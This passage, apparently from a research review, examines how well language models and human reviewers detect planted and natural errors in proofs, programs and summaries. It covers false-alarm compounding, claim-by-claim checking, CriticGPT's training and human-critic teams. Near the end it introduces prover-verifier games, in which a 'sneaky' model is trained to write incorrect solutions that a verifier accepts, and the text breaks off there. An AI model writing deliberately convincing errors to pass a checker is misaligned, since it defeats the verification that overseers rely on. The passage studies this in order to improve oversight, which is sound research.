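A model with internet access could also find planted errors without checking the argument. If the original paper is public, the model can find it and compare the two versions. Some of the BMJ's reviewers tracked down the original articles. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which describes a way of inserting contradictions into manuscripts, presents it as an advantage that a system cannot look up an invented error online, but that does not prevent this kind of comparison. Xi and colleagues told their models not to search the web. Using unpublished papers would be a stricter precaution.

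### Flawed solutions to hard questions

Shorter texts make it practical for experts to examine every error. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues collected solutions to difficult questions in several fields. Some contain planted errors and others contain natural ones:

| Collection | Texts | Source of the flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | 222 answers to medical exam questions | Mistakes that models made without being asked to |
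| GPQA Diamond Plus | 382 solutions to graduate-level science questions | Experts wrote flawed solutions |
| Modified TheoremQA | 190 solutions to problems that apply theorems | Models wrote flawed solutions on request |
| Python650 | 1,266 arguments about whether a program is correct | Models argued both for and against each program |
| CELS | 372 answers about law, surgery and Lojban | Experts marked the flaws in answers written by models |

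Lojban is an artificial language with a grammar based on formal logic. The errors in Python650 fall between planted and natural. A model that has to defend a faulty program must make an error somewhere, but the researchers don't choose where, so experts had to find the flaw afterwards.

The researchers tested eight models from late 2024 and the first half of 2025. Each model judged whether a text was correct, and if it rejected a flawed text, it also had to identify the error. Another model then decided whether this explanation matched the one an expert had given. The best localisation scores were as follows:

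| Collection | Best model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | 80.4% | 34.4% (one clinician) |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 69.1% | 78.5% (a model that could see the correct solution) |
| Modified TheoremQA | 87.4% | 90.5% (a model that could see the correct solution) |
| Python650, wrong verdict | 76.8% | 59.6% (human experts) |
| Python650, right verdict but faulty reasoning | 40.1% | 26.4% (human experts) |
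| CELS law | 81.9% | 58.7% (human experts) |
| CELS Lojban | 86.6% | 86.7% (one expert) |
| CELS surgery | 81.9% | 84.6% (majority of three clinicians) |

For two of the collections, Recchia and colleagues had no human scores, so they gave OpenAI's o3 both the correct and the flawed solution and asked it to describe the first error. Even with the correct solution, its description matched the expert's only 78.5% of the time on the science questions. That makes 78.5% a more realistic ceiling than 100%, and the best model without the correct solution came within 10 points of it, at 69.1%.

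The researchers measured detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of correct solutions accepted with the share of accepted solutions that were correct, and is 1 for a perfect checker. The best model scored 0.937 on the medical answers and 0.970 on the arguments about programs, but only 0.799 on the science questions. Half of the science solutions are correct, so a checker that accepted everything would score 0.67.

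GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4 had similar detection scores on the science questions but differed in localisation, which shows a gap between the two abilities. Subtracting a localisation percentage from an F1 score does not measure this gap. The best models had near-perfect detection scores but still failed to explain nearly a quarter of the flawed arguments that defended the wrong verdict on a program.

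The high detection scores may partly reflect a shortcut. Recchia and colleagues mostly chose errors serious enough to produce a wrong final answer, so a model can solve the question itself and reject any solution whose answer differs, without following the argument. This is a legitimate check, but it takes about as much work as solving the question from scratch, and it fails on any question the model can't solve.

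### The clinician's score

On the medical answers, the best model identified 80.4% of the errors and the clinician identified 34.4%. The clinician seems to have missed errors mainly by not noticing that anything was wrong. According to the extended version of the study by Recchia and colleagues, the clinician accepted 92% of the correct answers but rejected only 44% of the flawed ones. When the clinician rejected a flawed answer, the explanation appears to have been right about three quarters of the time.

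A gap of 46 percentage points is too large to attribute to chance, but the comparison involved only one person. Answers were also marked against one annotator's explanation of each error, so a clinician who noticed a different real problem got no credit. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that several clinicians together might have done better. Their surgery collection gives some support for this, since a majority vote of three clinicians scored slightly above the best model. However, the clinicians' score is based on only 39 flawed sentences, so the two are best treated as equal.

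The models may also have been trained on the questions, which come from a public medical exam dataset. If so, recalling the answers could have given them an advantage unrelated to checking.

### Right verdict, faulty reasoning

The hardest texts in the collection were arguments that reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. As an invented example, suppose a program sorts numbers correctly but crashes on an empty list. An argument that calls the program faulty because it sorts in the wrong order has the right verdict, but its reasoning is wrong. A checker who confirms only that the program is faulty will accept the argument.

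About half of the arguments in Python650 that defended the right verdict (314 of 633) had faulty reasoning. The models writing these arguments had been assigned the correct side but still often failed to identify what was wrong with the program.

The best model explained 40.1% of the flaws in these arguments, compared with 76.8% for arguments that reached the wrong verdict. The confidence interval printed beside the 40.1%, 74.1% to 86.7%, must be a misprint. With 294 arguments, the margin is about six percentage points either way. Recchia and colleagues examined the failures and found that both models and human annotators often missed subtle errors in arguments with the right conclusion.

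The human baseline of 26.4% is a poor measure of what a careful programmer could do. The experts agreed little with one another on this task, and Recchia and colleagues suggest the task may be inherently ambiguous. If some of the supposed flaws are debatable, no checker could get close to 100%.

I think the drop from 76.8% to 40.1% is more informative than the comparison with humans, because it compares the same models on the same kind of text. It suggests that a flawed argument is much easier to catch when its conclusion is wrong. This matters for checking proofs, where an invalid argument can easily end in a true theorem. In the boundedness example, a flawed proof of the original theorem would be harder to reject than a proof of the altered one, because the original has no counterexample.

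All of these scores are from 2025, and some were out of date within weeks. In March 2025, Recchia and colleagues reported that every model they had tested scored well below the human expert on the Lojban questions. OpenAI released o3 in April, and it matched the expert.

### Code

By 2025, models were already about as good as human experts at detecting faulty short programs. Python650 includes 633 programs that attempt to solve given problems, about half of them faulty. The best model tested by Recchia and colleagues had an F1 score of 0.981 at telling the correct programs from the faulty ones, against 0.984 for the human baseline. However, these programs are self-contained and have a stated goal. A bug in a large project may depend on several files, and there may be no exact description of what the code should do.

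In *BuggyMLE* (2026), researchers planted bugs in code for machine-learning projects and asked AI agents to repair them. Some of the planted changes made the project perform badly, while others were decoys. An agent that altered only the decoys failed, even if the project's performance recovered. A repair also failed if it merely bypassed the faulty code or introduced a new bug.

These rules make it harder for an agent to succeed by luck, but repair is a different task from finding a bug by reading. An agent that already knows a project is performing badly doesn't have to decide whether anything is wrong, and it may be able to test a change by seeing whether performance improves. A low repair score could mean that the agent never found the bug, or that it found the bug but couldn't fix it. The test therefore doesn't measure what share of planted bugs a model would notice in a code review,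 or how many false alarms it would raise.

Grading the repair of each planted bug separately would have required a very large number of calls to a model, so for the largest set of tasks the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 review all the changes to a project in a single pass. They compared judgments about individual bugs with those of human reviewers who worked blind.

Better evidence about false alarms in large code bases comes from searches for natural bugs rather than planted ones. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents examined a suspected vulnerability in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The suspected flaw would have let an attacker decipher messages by watching how the software responds to malformed ones. It did not exist, but every agent agreed that it was real, including those assigned to argue against it.

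The agents' agreement was very weak evidence because their errors were not independent. Agents built on similar models can accept the same false argument. A single test of the software settled the question after extensive reading had not.

Most false reports get less attention than this before they reach the software's maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. At that rate, they had to investigate more than 20 reports for every real flaw. The false-alarm rate, as defined earlier, can't be calculated from this figure, because nobody knows how much sound code the models examined without reporting anything.

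## How detection changes as proofs get longer

A longer proof gives a checker more chances to miss an error and more chances to object to a correct step. In most experiments that vary length, accuracy falls once proofs get long enough, and much of the drop comes from false alarms.

### One altered line

The swap of "closed" for "open" in the boundedness theorem comes from an experiment on proof length. Rameshkumar and colleagues chose short, medium and long proofs from NaturalProofs, a collection of ordinary written proofs. They picked a random line from each proof and had a language model change one thing in it so that the line became false but still made mathematical sense. Other edits turned "=" into "≠", "irrational" into "rational" and x² into x³. The tested models read the whole altered proof, judged whether it was correct and, if not, named the faulty line.

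Accuracy dropped abruptly as the proofs got longer. The paper plots the drop but gives no percentages. It covers five models, none newer than May 2025: DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, o3-mini and o3.

The researchers then gave models the original proofs, for which the right answer is "no error". Accuracy again dropped abruptly with length, so the planted errors can't be the only cause. Either the models raised more false alarms on long proofs, or the long proofs contained natural errors and garbled lines that the models flagged. Rameshkumar and colleagues describe the collection as noisy, so probably both happened.

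False alarms also lower the score on the altered proofs, because a model that names a sound line as the error gets no credit even if it would have detected the planted one.

The edits add some noise because the editing model received only the line it was changing and could not check whether the rest of the proof still worked. For example, changing "n = m" to "n > m" invalidates some proofs but not others.

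Half of the proofs in this collection have at most 16 lines and three quarters have at most 32, so a weakness that appears only in long proofs would affect a minority of them.

### Proofs in a minimal formal language

Formal proofs avoid the noise, because a program can determine whether each step is valid. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) used a language with a small set of rules for statements such as "A or B" and "if A then B". One rule derives B from A and "if A then B". A model can learn the whole language from a few pages of instructions, and checking a proof takes no mathematical knowledge.

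The main proof-checking test has 300 proofs, half of them correct. An automated theorem prover wrote 38, and the researchers planted errors in some of these. Four language models wrote the other 262, where any errors were natural, so the test measures detection of natural errors more than planted ones. The 24 models tested had to judge each proof and, if they rejected it, identify the first error.

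Proof length made little difference to detection. The median proof has 29 lines, and 90% have fewer than 50. Over this range, the ten best models declined only slightly, and the best of them stayed above 80% at every length. The 14 weaker models declined somewhat more. Arkoudas and Batzoglou report that length also had little effect on a harder set of considerably longer proofs, especially for the strongest models.

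Some models did badly because they gave most proofs the same verdict, a problem unrelated to length. DeepSeek-V3 rejected 291 of the 300 proofs, so it wrongly rejected at least 141 of the 150 correct ones. Llama 3.1 405B accepted 84% of all the proofs.

The researchers then built a set of 50 much longer proofs, between 720 and 987 lines each. The theorem prover wrote all of them, and the researchers planted a single small error in nine. These proofs contain an average of 215 sub-arguments that begin by assuming something, often nested five or six deep. Only four models took this test:

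| Model | Right verdicts, 300 short proofs | Right verdicts, 50 long proofs | Fewest possible false alarms on the 41 sound long proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94% | 69% | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 66% | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 52% | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 | not tested | 48% | 17 |

The last column follows from the totals. GPT-5.4 gave 26 wrong verdicts. Only nine proofs were flawed, so at most nine of those verdicts were misses and at least 17 were false alarms.

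Gemini 3.1 Pro gave about nine wrong verdicts on the short proofs. Even if all nine were false alarms, it rejected at most 6% of the sound short proofs, compared with at least 37% of the sound long ones.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou point out that all four models did worse than a checker that always answers "correct", which would score 82%. This comparison overstates how badly the models did, because such a checker has a balanced accuracy of only 50%. GPT-5.2 gave 33 right verdicts, so its balanced accuracy could be anywhere from 40% to 79%, depending on how many of the nine flawed proofs it caught. A model that sees one proof at a time also has no evidence that most of the others are sound.

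They also conclude that these models find it harder to decide whether a proof is correct than to point to the error, because scores fell by only two to four percentage points when the models had to do both. But only nine of the 50 proofs contained an error to point to, so the extra requirement could have lowered scores by at most 18 points, and a drop of two points is a single proof. The set is too small to show much about how well the models locate errors, or how often they miss them.

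All four models now have successors.

### How false alarms add up

Tests that ask for a verdict on every step usually count a sound proof as accepted only if the checker accepts all of its steps. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) is one of many papers that score verifiers this way. Suppose that a checker wrongly rejects each correct step with probability a, independently of the others. It accepts a sound proof of n steps with probability

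(1 − a)ⁿ

| Steps | a = 1% | a = 0.1% | a = 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 95% |
| 839 | 0.02% | 43% | 66% |

The last row is the average length of the long formal proofs. A checker that accepts 99% of correct steps is fairly reliable on a ten-step proof, but it rejects most sound proofs of 100 steps. To accept 95% of those, it can raise at most about one false alarm in every 2,000 steps.

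This arithmetic could explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's results without any loss of ability on long proofs. The long proofs are about 27 times as long as the average short one. If the model rejects 2% of sound short proofs, compounding would lead it to accept about 58% (0.98²⁷) of sound long ones. Its published score implies that it accepted between 41% and 63%. The long proofs also have deeper nesting and a different author, so this match doesn't prove that compounding was the cause.

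False alarms distort the results on flawed proofs as well. Many tests ask for the first error, which *FaithSieve* (2026) defines as the earliest step that makes the proof unreliable. Consider a checker that recognises every real error but wrongly rejects 1% of correct steps, and that stops at its first objection. If the planted error is equally likely to be in any step, the chance that the checker reaches it without stopping too early is

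(1 − (1 − a)ⁿ) ÷ (na)

Localisation accuracy falls by about a third, from 96% for ten-step proofs to 63% for 100-step proofs, even though the checker never fails to recognise an error.

When a checker gives only a verdict, its accuracy on flawed proofs can instead rise with length. A checker with the same false-alarm rate that recognises the planted error only half the time would reject 54% of flawed proofs with ten steps and 82% of those with 100. Longer proofs give it more chances to raise a false alarm, and a false alarm elsewhere in a flawed proof still leads to the right verdict. An experiment that used only flawed proofs and asked only for verdicts would therefore make this checker appear to get better with length.

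These figures assume independence, which fails in several ways. False alarms may cluster in certain proofs, such as those in unfamiliar notation. If a checker wrongly rejects 2% of steps in half of the proofs and none in the rest, its average rate is still 1%, but it accepts 57% of sound 100-step proofs instead of 37%. The rate may also rise with length, which would make the formula too optimistic.

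A model that misunderstands a rule can raise the same false alarm repeatedly. In the formal language, one rule derives B from "A or B" together with a statement that contradicts A. GPT-5.2 sometimes rejected valid uses of this rule because it misread the definition of a contradicting statement, but it accepted the same pattern in other proofs. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found this kind of inconsistency in every model they examined. Because the misreading was intermittent, each further use of the rule in a proof probably added another chance that GPT-5.2 would wrongly reject it.

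### More steps, longer dependencies or harder mathematics

Long proofs tend to differ from short ones in more than length. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) notes that a longer solution has more places where a subtle error can go unnoticed and a longer chain of dependencies to check. It uses Hard2Verify, a test set of AI-written solutions to competition problems, because the solutions are longer and the problems harder than those in the older ProcessBench. Because the two test sets differ in both length and difficulty, we can't tell from a lower score on Hard2Verify which was responsible.

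Rameshkumar and colleagues separated the effect of the number of steps from that of the difficulty of finding the relevant information, though in a simpler task than checking proofs. They gave models a list of one-way links, such as "5 leads to 3", and asked for a path between two points. In the simplest version, each point led to only one other, so the model only had to follow the chain. Accuracy still fell quickly on long chains. But when they listed the links in the order of the path, every model was nearly perfect.

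The path had just as many steps in either order, so the number of steps can't explain the failures. The order did change how far away the next link was. The researchers also read R1's reasoning on 20 larger networks with several branches, where it had wrongly concluded that no path existed. In 15 of the 20, it had left out a necessary link that it had written earlier. After that, its steps were generally correct but followed the wrong branch.

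A late step in a proof often relies on a premise stated many lines earlier, such as the domain of f in the boundedness theorem. If the result for chains also holds for proofs, an error should be harder to catch when the premise it violates is farther away, even when the proof's length stays the same.

The formal proofs remove the third factor, since they need no mathematical knowledge. Accuracy stayed nearly flat up to 50 lines, which suggests that a moderate number of extra lines does little by itself to reduce it. Comparisons with NaturalProofs need care, however, because a formal line applies a single rule, whereas a line of an ordinary proof may contain several inferences and use a theorem that the reader has to know.

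A cleaner experiment would take one proof with a planted error and change one thing at a time. Adding an unrelated but correct lemma gives the checker more places to look. Moving the violated premise further from the error lengthens the dependency, and replacing a routine step with a difficult one makes the mathematics harder. None of the experiments described here does all of this, and *FLAWS*, which used only full research papers, doesn't vary length.

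### Checking claim by claim

If length is the problem, one remedy is to make the checker look at a little of the proof at a time. The mildest way to do this is to ask for it in the prompt. One of the prompts in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) instructs the model to quote a few sentences, check them for gaps and invalid inferences, and repeat until it has covered the entire proof. This makes it harder for the model to skim, but the whole proof is still in its context.

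Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *NCV*, put a separate question to the model about each claim. Their method works as follows:

1. Break each step of a solution into single claims.
2. Take the claims in order. For each one, show the model the problem and the claims it has already accepted, and ask only whether the new claim is correct.
3. Ask more than once and combine the answers, either by majority or by letting one objection decide.
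4. Stop at the first rejected claim and report the step it came from. If the model rejects nothing, accept the solution.

The choice in the third step matters a lot for long proofs. Suppose again that each answer wrongly rejects a correct claim 1% of the time, and that the answers are independent. If rejecting a claim takes a majority of three answers, the rate falls to 0.03% per claim, and the method accepts 97% of sound proofs with 100 claims. If a single objection is enough, the rate rises to 3% and the method accepts only 5% of them. But a single objection also catches more errors. When each answer has a 50% chance of catching a given error, at least one of the three catches it 87.5% of the time, while a majority does so 50% of the time. Three answers from the same model are unlikely to be independent, so both effects are smaller in practice.

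Zhang and colleagues tested the method on ProcessBench, which has 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, from primary-school exercises to olympiad questions. Human experts had marked the first error in each flawed solution. The comparison is with a model that reads the whole solution eight times and takes a majority vote. For Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, the results were:

| Problems | Sound solutions accepted, whole text | Sound solutions accepted, claim by claim | Errors located, whole text | Errors located, claim by claim |
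|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (primary school) | 97.9% | 94.8% | 49.3% | 67.6% |
| MATH (competition) | 95.8% | 83.3% | 36.7% | 66.7% |
| OlympiadBench | 95.9% | 69.3% | 25.3% | 55.8% |
| Omni-MATH (advanced) | 92.5% | 67.6% | 24.1% | 55.9% |

Checking claim by claim located many more errors, but it also rejected far more sound solutions, particularly on the harder problems. Zhang and colleagues combine the share of errors located and the share of sound solutions accepted using a harmonic mean, which heavily penalises a low value in either. On OlympiadBench, this score rose from 40.0 to 61.9, while the ordinary average of the two rates rose only from 60.6% to 62.6%. Most of the apparent gain there came from accepting more false alarms in exchange for locating more errors, which is worthwhile only for someone who minds missed errors more.

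With Llama 3.3 70B, the ordinary average was lower on all four sets, and even the harmonic mean was no better overall.

The method appears to need very little output. Zhang and colleagues report that it wrote an average of 28 tokens (words or parts of words) per solution, compared with 177 for a single reading of the whole text and 1,619 for eight readings. But their tables are inconsistent about its accuracy. The main results list an average score of 69.0 for the version that answers only yes or no. A later comparison lists 61.4 for that version and 69.0 for one that writes out its reasoning for every claim. If the later comparison is right, the accuracies above come from the version that writes out its reasoning, while the 28-token average comes from the version that answers only yes or no.

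The token counts also exclude the text the model reads. Each question includes all the claims accepted so far, so this text grows roughly with the square of the proof's length. For a proof with 100 claims of equal size, the model reads about 50 times the length of the proof in a single round of questions.

### Rewriting a proof into self-contained parts

A checker could read much less if each part of the proof stated everything it depended on. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a language model rewrite a proof in this form. Each part, called a module, states its premises, its conclusion and the argument connecting them in ordinary mathematical language. A module may cite the conclusions of other modules, but the citations may not be circular.

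Checking then has four steps:

1. A model rewrites the proof as modules. A further check compares the modules with the original and sends back any that don't match.
2. The model checks each module in a separate call. It sees the module, the assumptions that apply to it and the statements of any modules it cites. It takes the cited modules as correct, but checks that the argument has established their premises.
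3. Another call reviews all the reported problems, discards those that are trivial or mistaken, and reaches a verdict.
4. The whole procedure runs several times, and the proof passes only if every run accepts it.

In the boundedness theorem, rewriting the proof as modules would turn the global error into a local one. One module would conclude that the limit α belongs to the interval, and it would have to list "closed" among its premises because its argument needs a closed interval. The altered theorem assumes only an open interval, so the conflict is visible within a few lines. In the terse version, which never discusses where α lies, the module about continuity has to assume that f is continuous at α, which no other module establishes.

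Barkallah and colleagues give a similar example from an AI's attempt at a 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problem. The proof first showed that a set could not contain both a number d and its negative −d. A later lemma treated this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. The checker caught the error when given the earlier result and the lemma side by side.

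They also prove a bound on how much text each check involves. Suppose that no module's premises, conclusion or argument exceeds L characters, and that a module inherits assumptions from at most D levels above it. Citing another module takes at least one character, so an argument can cite at most L of them. A single check therefore needs an amount of text proportional to at most

L × (L + D + 1)

A proof with twice as many modules needs twice as many checks, but each check stays the same length. That should help if models do worse as their input grows, a tendency known as context rot. The theorem doesn't establish how often the checks will be right, and it applies only to proofs already divided into short modules.

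### How much the rewriting helps

Barkallah and colleagues tested the method on natural errors of three kinds, each time against a model that reads the original text.

In a test with GPT-5.4 mini on the 200 competition proofs in Hard2Verify, both methods found about 90% of the faulty steps after eight runs. The rewritten proofs led to 28% fewer false alarms per proof.

The second set consists of 100 mathematics papers whose authors later corrected an error. The new method found more of the known errors than the ordinary one, but both still missed roughly 40% after eight runs. The gain in errors found was larger on these papers than on the competition proofs. This would be expected if the method mainly helps with length, but the papers also contain harder mathematics, which could also explain the difference. As with *FLAWS*, some of the apparent false alarms may be real errors.

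The third set is small but has better labels. It contains 16 AI-written attempts at research problems, in which expert referees identified 24 errors. With GPT-5.5, a single run found 66% of the errors, compared with 54% for the ordinary method, a difference of only about three errors. About three quarters of the objections were right in both cases.

Some experiments removed one part of the method at a time. In one, a model read the whole rewritten proof in one go instead of checking each module separately, and it still did better than when it read the original. Stating premises explicitly therefore seems to help by itself.

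Splitting the proof helped much less on its own. When the researchers used a separate call to check each step of the original proof, with the full solution as context, the model found fewer errors and raised fewer false alarms. It needed about 56 calls per solution to find as many errors as a single reading of the whole text. Showing the model each step without the rest of the solution gave worse results for both errors found and false alarms.

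Removing the review in the third step was especially harmful. When the method accepted every reported problem as genuine, it did worse than simply reading the original proof. The likely reason is that each extra module adds another chance of a false alarm, and the review is meant to filter those out.

Repeated runs bring back some of the false alarms. If one run accepts a sound proof 90% of the time and the runs are independent, eight runs all accept it only 43% of the time.

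### Errors that splitting hides

Splitting a proof can hide an error that isn't in any single part. For example, a proof about whole numbers might handle positive and negative n correctly but omit zero. Every claim is true, so a checker going claim by claim may find nothing to reject. In a pseudo-formal proof, one module has to contain the argument that the positive and negative cases together prove the theorem, and a checker can notice the gap there. This works only if the checker examines that final module as carefully as the others. Models that read whole papers also have trouble with omissions, as Litvak found in a test on psychology papers.

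A circular argument is even harder to detect. If lemma A relies on lemma B and lemma B relies on lemma A, each is valid on the assumption that the other is true, so checking each lemma separately cannot reveal the circularity. Barkallah and colleagues rule out circularity by examining the citations between modules.

The modules might also form a valid proof of the wrong theorem. For the research problems, Barkallah and colleagues therefore added a step that compares the theorem in the proof with the one the problem asked for.

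A harder problem is that the rewriting can remove the error before checking begins. A model may write "closed" because the boundedness theorem is normally stated that way, and every module will then be correct. Barkallah and colleagues instruct the model not to repair or strengthen the proof, and they check each module against the original. But that check requires a model to notice a small change in a long text, which is much like finding the planted error itself.

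In their tests, dropping the comparison made the results only slightly worse and cut the cost by about a quarter. Silent repairs may therefore be uncommon in AI-written competition proofs. They could be more common when someone has altered one word of a famous theorem.

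## Critics trained on planted errors

The checkers described so far were general-purpose language models following instructions, but developers can also train a model specifically as a critic. Planted errors help with this training because the grader knows what the critic should have found. Researchers often judge a critic by how many more errors people find with its help.

### Critiques of summaries

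Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained OpenAI models to criticise summaries, each covering one aspect of a short story or article. In one example, the summary gave a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the story was set in a video game.

The models learned by imitating critiques that people had written of earlier models' summaries, so the errors they trained on were natural. For the test, people wrote summaries with a deliberately planted, hard-to-detect flaw and described the flaw separately.

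Other people then listed every flaw they could find in a summary, either alone or with eight critiques from the best model to draw on. With this help they listed about 50% more flaws, both in the misleading summaries and in honest ones by people and models. For the misleading summaries, the author of each one checked the results:

| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Readers who found the intended flaw | 27% | 45% |
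| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

Readers who see eight suggestions might accept bad ones, which would inflate the number of flaws they list. That can't be the whole explanation, because the first row counts only a flaw that the author planted.

The share of valid criticisms hardly changed, but readers made more criticisms in total, so they also made more invalid ones. Judging from the figures, invalid criticisms rose from about 0.23 per summary to about 0.39.

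Even with help, readers missed more than half of the planted flaws. They had no time limit and were told to take long enough to cover every possible criticism at least 90% of the time. The summaries were at most a paragraph long, although the passages they described were 2,048 to 3,840 tokens long.

### Recognising a flaw without explaining it

Saunders and colleagues also asked whether a model can explain every flaw that it recognises. They had trained the same model both to estimate the probability that a summary was flawed and to write critiques, so they could compare the two abilities directly:

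1. The model writes two summaries in answer to the same request.
2. The researchers note which summary the model considers less likely to be flawed.
3. The model also writes a critique of each summary. A person judges whether each critique is valid and how serious the flaw is, and the researchers note which summary comes out better.
4. People rate the quality of the summaries chosen in each way.

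The probabilities picked out better summaries than the critiques did, so the model had recognised flaws that it failed to explain. The gap was about the same for small models as for large ones. A gap also appeared on a logic puzzle, but the critiques did better on addition and reading-comprehension questions. An addition error takes little explaining, because the critique only has to name one wrong digit and correct it.

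The gap on summaries may not come entirely from specific flaws the model detected. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model might correctly judge a summary to be poor because it recognises the style of a labeller who tends to write poor summaries, without having detected any particular flaw.

If the gap is real, a test of detection alone overstates how much a model can help a human judge, because a judge who knows only that a proof is probably wrong still has to find the error.

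### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

Two years later, OpenAI used planted errors to train a critic as well as to test it. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that comments on short programs written by ChatGPT. The contractors who produced its training data had a median of five years' experience with Python, the language of the programs. The training worked as follows:

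1. A contractor edits a program to add a subtle bug, then describes the bug as if reporting it in a code review.
2. The contractor runs an existing critic on the program three times. If it finds the bug every time, the contractor tries a trickier one.
3. The same contractor ranks three critiques by models alongside the description from step 1, and records whether each critique found the planted bug and whether it reported any problems that don't exist.
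4. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict these rankings.
5. Reinforcement learning trains the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

In one example, a function was supposed to create several separate empty lists. The contractor changed the function to create a single list with several references to it. The output looks the same at first, but an item added through one reference appears in all of them.

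The rule in step 2 is fairly lenient. A critic that finds a bug 90% of the time has a 27% chance of missing it at least once in three independent attempts (1 − 0.9³), so many bugs that the critic usually catches would still qualify. Contractors also didn't always follow the rule. Still, McAleese and colleagues found that the rule made bugs noticeably harder to find for both critics and the research team.

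### What CriticGPT caught

CriticGPT caught more of the planted bugs in the test set than ChatGPT did, and both caught substantially more than human contractors. McAleese and colleagues plot these catch rates but don't state the percentages. When contractors compared critiques without knowing who had written them, they preferred CriticGPT's to a human's more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% on natural ones.

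Contractors had looked for bugs that a model sometimes missed, which if anything made the test harder for models, so the selection of bugs can't explain why the models beat the humans. The human reviewers spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program, but McAleese and colleagues found that these reviewers made fewer comments than the models and sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved. The researchers also say that some people could surely outperform the models.

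The researchers estimate that training the critic improved it about as much as using 30 times more pre-training compute would have. Pre-training is the initial stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and it usually accounts for much of the cost of building the model.

CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT answers that a contractor had already rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When it reported a problem, another contractor read the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases decided that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When contractors reread "flawless" answers without a critique, they lowered the rating that much for only 6% of them.

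These percentages suggest that a second reader's time is better spent on flagged answers. They don't show that the critic found four times as many bad answers, because the 24% covers only the answers it flagged. If it flagged one answer in ten, it would have exposed problems in 2.4% of all answers, fewer than a second reader without a critic. It would have to flag more than a quarter of all answers to do better. Some of the difference between the percentages might also come from critiques that persuaded contractors to mark down answers they would otherwise have accepted.

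McAleese and colleagues then trained critics without planted bugs, using only comparisons of critiques of unmodified code. These critics did much worse on both planted and natural bugs. GPT-4 scored the critiques, as the researchers didn't run a human evaluation of these models.

McAleese and colleagues suspect that planted bugs help because they make the grading more reliable, rather than because they show the critic more examples of mistakes. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when they had no particular bug to look for, and agreed more when they did. Without planted bugs, the reward model therefore had to learn from inconsistent rankings. In its announcement of CriticGPT, OpenAI gives a similar reason for having the person who planted a bug also compare the critiques.

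The researchers also trained classifiers to judge whether somebody had tampered with a program. In the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, the critics still found the planted bug about 54% of the time. The classifier and the critics were separate models, so this doesn't contradict the gap that Saunders and colleagues found within a single model. But it means a poor result from a classifier is weak evidence that a critic will fail too.

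### Catching more bugs and inventing more

A critic that makes more claims is more likely both to mention the real bug and to report one that doesn't exist. McAleese and colleagues found that the models that invented bugs most often were also the most likely to catch real ones.

An example in their paper shows both tendencies. ChatGPT had written a function that was supposed to open files only if they were inside a folder called "/safedir". The function checked only whether the file's path began with "/safedir", so it would also open files in a folder called "/safedir-old". CriticGPT correctly reported this security hole, but it also exaggerated by warning that opening files only for reading could create vulnerabilities.

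To control the trade-off, the researchers used a search procedure when the critic was running. It repeatedly makes the critic quote a passage and comment on it, keeps the most promising versions according to the reward model, and continues from those. It ends up with 28 candidate critiques and picks the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + c × number of passages criticised

A larger value of c favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also report more that don't exist. The user can change c without retraining the critic. McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting would be best for training other models, because finding out would mean repeating the whole training process at each setting.

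The search also compensated for a side effect of training. Without the search, CriticGPT was more cautious than ChatGPT and could be less thorough on natural bugs, partly because it had learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the planted errors.

Another way to reduce false alarms is to have a person edit the critique. In tests of human-critic teams, a contractor started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, change or add to them. Contractors often deleted comments but less often added any. The teams' critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and far more thorough than those contractors wrote alone. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's critiques, but more than those contractors wrote alone.

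So the human mostly filtered out false alarms. This works as long as judging a reported bug is easier than finding one, which Saunders and colleagues explicitly assume. A team also depends on the critic to catch whatever the human would have missed, and if the human rarely adds comments, most errors the critic misses go uncaught.

A critic that makes more claims doesn't always find more flaws. *VeriPhy* (2026) tested a critic for world models, which are AI systems that simulate how physical scenes unfold. The researchers gave the critic written lessons drawn from earlier examples, without changing its weights. It found 340 of 502 flaws without lessons and 375 with 33 lessons. The first eight lessons, drawn from 25 clips, produced the whole gain. With more lessons, the critic made more claims per clip, but it found some new flaws while missing others it had found before.

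| Lessons | Claims per clip | Flaws found, of 502 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 340 |
| 8 | 15.1 | 375 |
| 33 | 16.7 | 375 |

### Training a model to write convincing errors

Writing subtle bugs by hand is slow, and McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to do it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did something similar with primary-school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained a language model, the prover, to write solutions that a smaller model, the verifier, would accept. These solutions had to be correct when the prover was in its "helpful" role and incorrect when it was in its "sneaky" role.

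Training proceeds in rounds:

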